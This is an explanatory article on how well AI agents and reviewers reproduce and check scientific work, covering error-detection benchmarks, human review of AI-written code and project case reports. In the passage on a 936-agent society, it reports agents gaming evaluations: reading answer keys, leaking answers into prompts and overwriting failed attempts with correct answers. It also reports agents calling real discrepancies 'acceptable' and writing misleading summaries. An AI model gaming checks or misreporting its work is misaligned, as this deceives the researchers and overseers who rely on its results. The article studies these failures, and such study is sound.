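In 212 of the 251 data cases, the agent could not get the data it needed. For example, the registry dropped Detroit from its standard releases in 2022, so current files can't be used to recreate some earlier patient groups. The agent's own errors included selecting the wrong patients and not following the paper's method.

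The agent's error rate is 19.2% if we count every failure against it, and 2.2% if we count only the failures that Liu and colleagues traced to it. The true rate could be higher than 2.2%. The researchers used a language model to classify the causes and then reviewed its diagnoses against saved evidence. In 39 of the data cases, they attributed a mismatch to something like revised records, which is harder to confirm than a missing file. If the agent was responsible for all 39 and for the 26 unclear cases, its error rate would be 5.2%. That figure would still leave out any faulty analyses that happened to give the published number.

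Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the immigration article that had inspired the 73-team study. Both agents reproduced the numbers perfectly with the original code. Without it, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% to three decimal places, even when it had the method and the published results. The article did not mention several choices that affected the numbers, such as how to treat the value 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the income data. The published table also contained a misprint that marked one result as more significant than it was, so an agent that calculated this result correctly would not match the table.

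People also have trouble reproducing published results. In *The reliability of replications*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) asked 85 teams to reproduce results from a published study on immigration. Teams that received the original code matched 76.9% of the numbers to two decimal places, and teams that received only a description of the methods and results matched 48.1%. Both groups did better at reproducing whether an effect was positive or negative and whether it was significant. Teams with the code were correct 95.7% of the time, and teams without it 89.3%. On a similar measure, the agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' study scored above 91% when they had the method and results but no code.

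If an agent fails to match the expert's baseline, the tester therefore has reason to investigate before blaming the model. The tester needs to know whether the agent had the same data as the expert, whether the instructions specified every choice that affects the number, and whether another person could reproduce the baseline.

The range of reasonable answers also varies between fields. Liu and colleagues had two agents study the questions behind the 20 cancer papers independently, and none of the 39 comparable reports contradicted a paper's central conclusion. They also had agents look for alternative methods that would change the published findings, and the agents flagged 55 of 579. But a coauthor with medical expertise examined ten of the flagged analyses and found that nine did not justify a different conclusion and one needed further study. Counting cancer cases by age or sex requires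 less judgement than measuring attitudes to welfare, so an agent that reaches a different conclusion about cancer trends is more likely to have made a mistake or used different data.

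## Can reviewers find the errors?

When a reviewer reports no problems, the work may be sound or the reviewer may have missed something. To help tell which, testers plant a known error in a paper or program, give it to a person or a language model to review, and check whether the review mentions the error.

### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of the errors that a reviewer finds, and precision is the share of the reported problems that are real. Suppose a program contains 10 errors and a reviewer reports 12 problems, 8 of them real. Recall is 8/10, or 80%, and precision is 8/12, or 67%.

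A reviewer could reach 100% recall by objecting to every line, so recall means little without precision. But precision also depends on how common errors are. Suppose an automated reviewer flags 99% of flawed papers and, by mistake, 10% of sound ones. If *p* is the share of papers that are flawed, then:

precision = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to 1,000 papers.

| Flawed papers | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
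|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (1%) | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 100 (10%) | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| 840 (84%) | 832 | 16 | 98% |

In the first row, someone has to check 109 flagged papers to find the ten that are wrong, and may well stop taking the flags seriously before finishing. In the last row, almost every flag is correct, but a reviewer that flagged all 1,000 papers without reading them would still have a precision of 84%.

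Testers can measure recall directly by planting errors, because they know where those errors are. Precision takes more work to measure, because a paper can also contain mistakes that the testers did not plant. An expert therefore has to judge each alarm that doesn't match a planted error.

### The CRED benchmark

From January to April 2026, Project APE at the University of Zurich used AI to produce 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and laws. Checking them all by hand would have cost too much. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested whether language models could check the papers instead.

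They first wrote the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which sorts the errors in such papers into types. Their benchmark measures how many errors of these types a model detects. They give the example of a paper that claims to have downloaded US census data, run a particular kind of regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points. Each of these claims is either true or false, and a reliable checker should catch the false ones.

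On papers with a single error, recall (the share of errors found) rose quickly. Roughly 18 months before the study, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a configuration called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of a review with 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year.

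The precision results come from a different configuration, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott selected it. An expert judged whether its findings were valid. Combining its precision with the newer model's 99% recall would be a mistake. A model can find more errors by reporting more problems, so the newer model's precision could be better or worse.

Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. The 99% figure applies only to papers with one error, because the tests with two did not yet include all the newest models. Even if recall stayed constant, each additional error would be another chance to miss one, so many papers with several errors would be only partly corrected.

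The models' confidence scores were also too unreliable to show which papers still needed a human reviewer. This makes automated checking less useful, because the obvious way to save experts' time is to send them only the doubtful cases.

Papers with exactly one error may be unusual in practice. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes an *Economist* article reporting that when the Zurich researchers ran an AI verifier on their 1,000 papers, it found errors in every paper and severe errors in 842. Many of the papers seem likely to contain several errors, in which case the single-error score overstates how well a verifier would do on them. The figure of 842 is the verifier's own count, so it may include false alarms.

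For a rough comparison with human work, *The Economist* had the research-checking company Refine examine 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted. Several AI models reviewed the papers, and a person checked the results for serious errors. The models flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. An editor would still need someone to work out which issues mattered.

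### When the paper and the code disagree

A paper can describe one method while its code implements another. Shen and colleagues found this mismatch in many agent-written reports, and people make the same mistake. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested whether language models notice such mismatches.

One of their examples is a neural network that adjusts its internal values by multiplying them by one number and adding another. In the paper, these two numbers can take any value, but the code first squeezes both into the range from 0 to 1, so the network cannot make some of the adjustments the paper describes.

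Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected 92 real discrepancies from 72 papers. They found 42 in problem reports users had posted alongside public code, and 50 in articles by researchers who had tried to reproduce published work. They also had GPT-5 create 543 artificial discrepancies by altering the code behind 204 other papers, in fields including physics, statistics and biology.

Each of the 22 models received a paper and its code and had to list the differences. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real discrepancies (46.7%). When the better models reported a discrepancy, it was usually there. The task was harder with long inputs and with papers that the models had not seen in training.

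These models worked from a single prompt, and newer ones might do better, particularly as agents that can run the code. The test also leaves out ordinary bugs. Baumgärtner and Gurevych count only meaningful conflicts between the described method and the code, so a wrong equation that appears in both the paper and its code doesn't count.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Among the real discrepancies in this dataset, 55% were cases where the paper and the code did different things, and 45% were omissions, where one contained a step that the other left out. Among the artificial discrepancies, only 22% were omissions. The models had particular trouble with steps that the paper omitted, so a test with too few of these would make the models look better than they are. Baumgärtner and Gurevych therefore added 13 more artificial examples of steps missing from the paper.

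Planted errors may also be easier to find because they are isolated. If a tester takes a correct heat-flow paper and halves the diffusivity in one line of the code, the text, tables and test cases still contain the right value, and a careful reader can spot the contradiction. An author who misunderstands the diffusivity will probably halve it everywhere. The reviewer then has no contradiction to spot and has to know the right value from another source.

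Planted errors are not always easy to find, though. For *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used language models to insert errors that invalidated a key claim, producing 713 paper-error pairs. According to Baumgärtner and Gurevych, models struggled to find most of the errors.

Tests on natural errors have their own bias because they can include only mistakes that somebody has already noticed. The 2025 study *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 91 errors in 83 published papers. Each error was serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, found 21.1% of them with a precision of 6.1%, or about 15 false alarms for every real error it found. When models repeated a review, they rarely found the same error again.

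The measured precision may be somewhat too low, because nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in a published paper. A scorer who relies on the known ones will count any newly discovered error as a false alarm. The recall is not very far from the 30% that early reasoning models achieved on the CRED benchmark, but the papers and types of error differed too much for a close comparison.

Very large searches for natural errors are now possible, but they have the same problem. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes an automated check of 4,452 replication packages, the data and code that economists publish with their articles. The check flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be anything from a misprint to a wrong conclusion, so this count is little help in estimating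 how many articles are unreliable until someone sorts the flags by cause and importance.

### Programmers and silent defects

Many people who use AI-written code have to review it themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people review code for short Python tasks. Each participant asked a coding agent to write a function and could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

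Each person did six tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with an error that the supplied checks exposed, and one with a silent defect, meaning the program broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, and a test with a cancelled charge would not.

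The study produced usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 attempts (39%). The other 43 failed at different points.

| Where the review broke down | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
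| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

In two-thirds of the failures, the participant never tested a specific requirement. Participants went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 attempts, but they mostly ran tests that the faulty program could pass, much as the agents did in the finite element study. Some simply asked the agent to check its own code.

Participants were usually confident even when they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect.

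Experience with Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants fixed 18 of 35 defects (51%) in the second round, up from 10 of 36 (28%) in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks were better. In the first round, 15 attempts produced a result that exposed the defect, and participants recognised the defect in 11 of them. In the second, they recognised it in 19 of 20 such attempts.

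It's unclear how much of this improvement would last outside the laboratory. Participants saw their first-round results before starting the second, and one said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. The study had no comparison group without this feedback, so practice could also explain the gain.

Suspicion may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an error the checks had exposed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second group had just six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If the result holds up, a mostly reliable agent could be hard to supervise, because each correct program would make the user less likely to catch the next wrong one.

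Participants fixed the defect 75% of the time in the billing task but only 8% of the time in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The participants were also not scientists checking work in their own field.

### A randomised comparison from 2024

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested researchers on published social science at seven one-day events between February and November 2024. The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers in 103 teams to work without AI, with ChatGPT as an assistant, or under ChatGPT's direction.

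Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for coding errors and suggest further tests of the findings. The organisers had already found errors in the studies but had not published them, so neither the teams nor ChatGPT could look them up. These were natural errors, such as wrongly merged datasets and regressions that differed from the article's description.

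| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

An error counted as major if it could in theory affect the article's claims. The human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as the AI-assisted teams. After adjusting for differences between the teams and events, the gap was about one major error per team, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

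The 37% is very weak evidence of what AI can do now. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are older than the reasoning models that scored about 30% on the CRED benchmark. The AI-led teams were also not allowed to read the article, code or data themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT, which often lost track of long material. A current agent can open the files, run the code and fix its own scripts.

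The drop in major errors found by AI-assisted teams is more interesting because it concerns how people behave when they have help. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that these teams may have left some of the responsibility to the AI. But everyone knew which group they were in, so researchers working without AI may have tried harder to prove their worth. The experiment also used only 12 studies.

On average, the teams missed 85% of the known errors. Brodeur and colleagues' estimates of the differences between the groups imply that even the human-only teams found only roughly 22% of them, compared with 18% for AI-assisted teams and 7% for AI-led teams. More time would probably have helped, but seven hours from a team of about three is more than most peer reviewers can offer.

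### When an expert still has to check

An automated reviewer can most safely replace an expert when the errors it reports are easy to confirm. If it reports that a table shows 0.034 where the code produces −0.034, anyone can check by rerunning the code. It can also be worth using when the code would otherwise go unchecked. Brodeur and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one economics study, which is a lot for a journal that publishes hundreds.

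Much automated review runs no code. According to *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, a Stanford talk, the AAAI-26 conference added an AI review for 22,977 papers, but no comparable system yet reruns numerical experiments at that scale. A reviewer that reads only the paper cannot find a halved diffusivity in the code.

A reviewer's failure to find an error is weaker evidence than an error report that someone has confirmed. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using AI agents in economic theory, treats each objection from its AI verifier as something a person still has to check. It also warns that when a verifier fails to break a claim, this shows only that the attempts it made did not work. If the system that wrote the proof and the one that checks it accept the same false step, the error is missed. Using two different models does not fully solve this problem, as the separate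 coder and tester in the finite element study showed.

Someone also has to judge questions that have no output to compare with, such as whether an epidemic model should allow for government intervention or whether a regression leaves out an important difference between countries. *The Economist* reports a similar limit in economic theory, where Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace human judgement in locating one.

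Users of an automated reviewer need to calibrate it against experts for these questions, and for any new field or type of error. An expert can judge a random sample of its alarms to estimate precision, and review a random sample of the papers it passed to estimate how many errors it misses. The second sample has to be random because the models' confidence scores poorly predict where the misses are. Each LLM judge also needs its own calibration, because different judges can reach quite different verdicts, as they did on the *Into the Unknown* papers.

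A review that finds no errors is weaker evidence if the expert often misses flawed papers. Suppose an expert reviews 100 papers that the system passed and finds nothing wrong. If the expert never misses a flawed paper, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of flawed papers is about 3%. If the expert would catch only one in five, the limit is about 15%.

Comparing two reviewers can give a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose an expert finds 20 errors in a set of papers and the automated reviewer finds 30, and 15 of these are found by both. The automated reviewer found 15 of the expert's 20, which suggests that it finds 75% of all errors. If so, its 30 errors are 75% of a total of 40. Together they found 35 different errors, so about five remain.

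This estimate assumes that the machine is no more likely to find the errors the expert found than the ones the expert missed. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious mistakes, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. Planting a few subtle errors in the expert's papers as well would show how much the expert tends to miss.

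## Reports from scientists and agents at work

Reports from real projects show how scientists and agents handle difficulties that tests leave out, such as awkward data formats, goals that start out vague, and work that takes months. But these reports rarely include a comparison group, so it's hard to tell how the same work would have gone without AI. There is also usually no known answer to score the results against, and authors can list only the errors they noticed.

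### Rewriting old scientific software

In July 2026 OpenAI published *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, in which Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues collected accounts of eight software projects, mostly in genetics. Most of the teams had an older program whose results the new code had to match, an advantage that new research lacks.

The MHCflurry software predicts which protein fragments a cell will display to the immune system. Its neural networks depended on an outdated software library, and the developers wanted to switch to a newer one without changing the predictions. In early 2026, two agents, Claude Code and Codex, took turns writing and reviewing the code, and changed nearly 10,000 lines. The new version can load the old trained networks, so the developers could run both versions on the same inputs. For 315 combinations of protein fragments and immune-system gene variants,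 the two versions' predictions agreed to within a very small tolerance.

The conversion took a lot of human checking. The two libraries have different default settings, such as those for handling the edges of an array, so networks that looked identical gave different numbers. One developer had tried the same conversion with older models in early 2025. He converted one component in a week and then gave up.

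A second team rewrote STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where in the genome each piece of sequenced RNA came from. The team ran STAR and the new program, rustar-aligner, on 10,000 yeast sequences (called reads) and compared the results read by read. Agreement stalled at about 90% because several bugs overlapped. Fixing one lowered agreement, and the agent would then undo the fix. The team solved this by letting the agent add debugging output to STAR, then following single reads through both programs to see where they diverged. One bug was a ≥ where STAR has a >. Agreement eventually passed 99.8%, not counting differences that come from STAR's own random choices.

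The read-by-read comparison did not cover every part of the output. When the team ran rustar-aligner inside a full analysis pipeline, they found that it added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average. It also left out information that a later program needed to estimate gene activity.

In the third project, Philip Ewels of the software company Seqera combined 15 quality-control tools into one program, RustQC. It cut the running time on a dataset of 186 million reads from about 15½ hours to 15 minutes. Ewels checked the program by running the standard pipeline with the old tools and again with RustQC, then comparing the output files. He did not read the code line by line. The first version took days to write, but matching the old results took another month. The agent had usually identified the remaining differences but tended to call them "acceptable".

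Ewels also found that many unusual cases appeared only in large, real datasets, which is a reason for some caution about the STAR comparison. A bug that affects one read in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of showing up among 10,000 reads, but would affect about 1,900 reads in a dataset the size of Ewels's.

Matching an old program also preserves its mistakes. If STAR puts some reads in the wrong place, a perfect copy will do the same and pass every comparison. When agents add something new, there may be no old output to match. In a project on a statistics package, the agents' new methods gave plausible results, but the team found they were wrong by testing them on simulated data and running other checks. In another project, the test itself was faulty, and its false alarm led the agents to change correct code.

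### OpenAI's interest in the report

Two employees of OpenAI, which sells Codex, led the study, and OpenAI staff contributed to three of the eight accounts. Li and colleagues collected the accounts after the work had finished and did not reproduce every result. They call the projects a narrow selection and say the claims about time saved rest largely on the teams' own judgement.

The report is nevertheless candid. The teams describe many failures, and one of its main findings is that an agent's own assessment is not reliable evidence that the work is finished. OpenAI repeats this finding in its article of the same name (2026). It also says that all eight projects used Codex, three of them alongside Claude Code, although the STAR team mentions only Claude Code.

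### A society of 936 agents

For 12 weeks in 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that wrote studies, posted them on a shared server and reviewed each other's work. Human operators chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues describe the experiment in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

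The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from, a sensible response to the misattributed numbers in the *Into the Unknown* papers. Other agents recalculated headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every one they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. However, a ledger can't show that the code behind a file was right, and the number of corrections is weak evidence of how many errors remained.

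Reading the code exposed problems that were not apparent from the papers. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, and the agent that edited it inspected the code of three submissions. One program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor warned it, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

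The journal's referees, which read only the text, did much worse. They spotted the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection therefore raised the odds that a draft was faulty by a factor of only 1.1.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned a paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. Running the scripts was a much better way to find out which criticisms mattered than relying on the referees' labels. The scripts tested only problems that referees had already suspected, so these figures don't measure how many flaws everyone missed.

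The setting also made checking easier than in much of science. Most of the experiments used small language models, so an agent could rerun them. Agents were less reliable when they had to interpret results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a limit on server requests and presented them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

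The study compared 202 agent papers with matched human preprints. Two Gemini models rated the agent papers higher for rigour and for not overstating claims, but slightly lower for novelty. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory. I would not put much weight on these scores, because the raters saw only the text.

 The study's own checks support that caution: all 21 of the text-only LLM judges it tested failed a simple comparison with scrambled text.

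### Chemicals at polluted sites

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research* (Seto, 2026) describes an ordinary data analysis. Seto, an environmental health researcher, asked an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 to find US Superfund sites (heavily polluted places on a federal clean-up list) where certain nitrogen-containing chemicals threaten human health.

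The agent interpreted "nitrogenous organic chemicals" more broadly than Seto intended. Seto fixed this by filtering on 15 registry numbers, each of which identifies a single chemical. The code also covered only four north-western states, but he wanted national results as well. This may have been a misunderstanding, since he had asked for those states in a separate request. The corrected analysis found 181 sites.

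The most serious error came when Seto asked the agent to group sites with similar mixtures of chemicals. The government file has a separate row for each combination of site, chemical and material, so a site with benzidine in both its soil and its groundwater has two rows. The agent treated every row as a separate site, then finished the analysis and drew figures from the meaningless groups.

Seto noticed the error because the total did not match the 181 sites from the earlier step. To work out why, he had to know how the file was organised. He had the agent rearrange the data into one row per site, and the new groups added up to 181. Another error took no special knowledge to notice, because outdated commands stopped the code for an interactive map from running.

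This check worked because Seto had a number to compare with. It would not have caught a mistake in the 181 itself, such as a missing chemical, because both steps would have contained the same error. Seto was also the only person checking, so the account can't show what a second expert would have found.

### Repeating a clinical analysis

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) covers similar everyday work, this time with a published analysis for comparison. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from an earlier study of 7,802 eyes with a disease that damages central vision, but not the original article or code.

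The researchers ran it 27 times, using three kinds of request in three versions of Claude, with three runs of each combination. Nine runs produced only research questions. Another nine started from a short description of the aims, and the last nine from a detailed statistical plan.

One of the main results is a hazard ratio of 1.434, which means that eyes able to read five more letters on a chart at the start reach good vision at a 43% higher rate. The table compares the runs with the published analysis.

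| | Short description | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that finished | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Correct number of eyes | 2 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| Hazard ratio within 1%, where reported | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

With the short description, seven runs included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The researchers trace the error to a strict inequality, as in the STAR project. The error barely changed the hazard ratio, but it appeared in all six runs from two of the three versions of Claude. A user who repeated the analysis with either version to check it would have found perfect agreement.

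With the detailed plan, the agent got the number of eyes right in most runs, but it often included the number of injections in the model, despite an instruction to leave it out and an explanation of why. Four of the eight hazard ratios implied a 22% to 26% increase in hazard instead of 43%. In one of these runs, another error raised a measure of the model's predictive accuracy from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one.

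The agent also wrote a summary of each finished analysis. Eight of the 17 were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two had errors that could mislead a doctor. In one of those two, the agent claimed that a drug was superior when the published study had found no such effect. In the other, it reported that eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical instead of looking for a mistake.

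The published analysis assumed that some effects stay constant over time, which the data contradict, and it did not account for patients who contributed both eyes. The agent usually repeated these choices without checking them. An agent that handled these problems better might have got a different hazard ratio and been scored as wrong.

These error rates come from one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned, so they may not apply elsewhere.

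### How scientists checked code in 2024

O'Brien surveyed 199 researchers at the University of Michigan in May 2024, before agents were common, and interviewed 14 of them for *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025). Most used ChatGPT in a web browser and copied the code into their own programs.

Eleven of the 14 said they ran the code and looked at the output. Five read the code line by line, and only two mentioned explicit tests. Four relied partly on the model's own explanation.

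Most of the researchers were confident that they could catch errors, but O'Brien found three cases in their chat logs where they had missed something. One researcher had asked for a program to process a signal. ChatGPT's version smoothed the data over a window twice as long as requested, and its step for merging duplicate events did nothing. The researcher noticed only when O'Brien asked. In another case, ChatGPT removed the lines that switched on a camera, and the researcher lost a night of data. O'Brien saw only some of the logs, so these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate.

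### Why satisfied users and high error rates can both be real

In *SWE-bench Science*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the best agent they tested fixed fewer than half of the problems it was given in scientific software. Yet the teams in OpenAI's report finished their projects and were mostly pleased with the results.

Part of the explanation is that a test usually scores what an agent submits on its own, while a user judges the result after rounds of correction. At 90% agreement with STAR, rustar-aligner would have failed any strict test, but its developers kept working until agreement exceeded 99.8%.

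Users also don't count the errors they never notice. Suppose an agent does 100 analyses and gets 60 right. Of the other 40, 20 fail visibly and 20 are silently wrong. The scientist fixes all the visible failures and catches eight of the silent ones, about the same share as programmers caught in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. A tester would report a 40% error rate. The scientist would remember fixing 28 mistakes and believe that all 100 results were correct, although 12 were still wrong.

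Scientists can also be satisfied with AI-written code for reasons other than accuracy. RustQC saves more than 15 hours on a large dataset, and MHCflurry's developers finished a job they had put off for years. A scientist could reasonably accept a month of checking in return for benefits like these.

Finally, people are more likely to write about projects that worked. OpenAI's report mentions Ewels's short-lived, failed attempts at a similar rewrite in 2025 and the abandoned MHCflurry conversion only as background to later successes. A team that gave up for good would have had no finished project to contribute.
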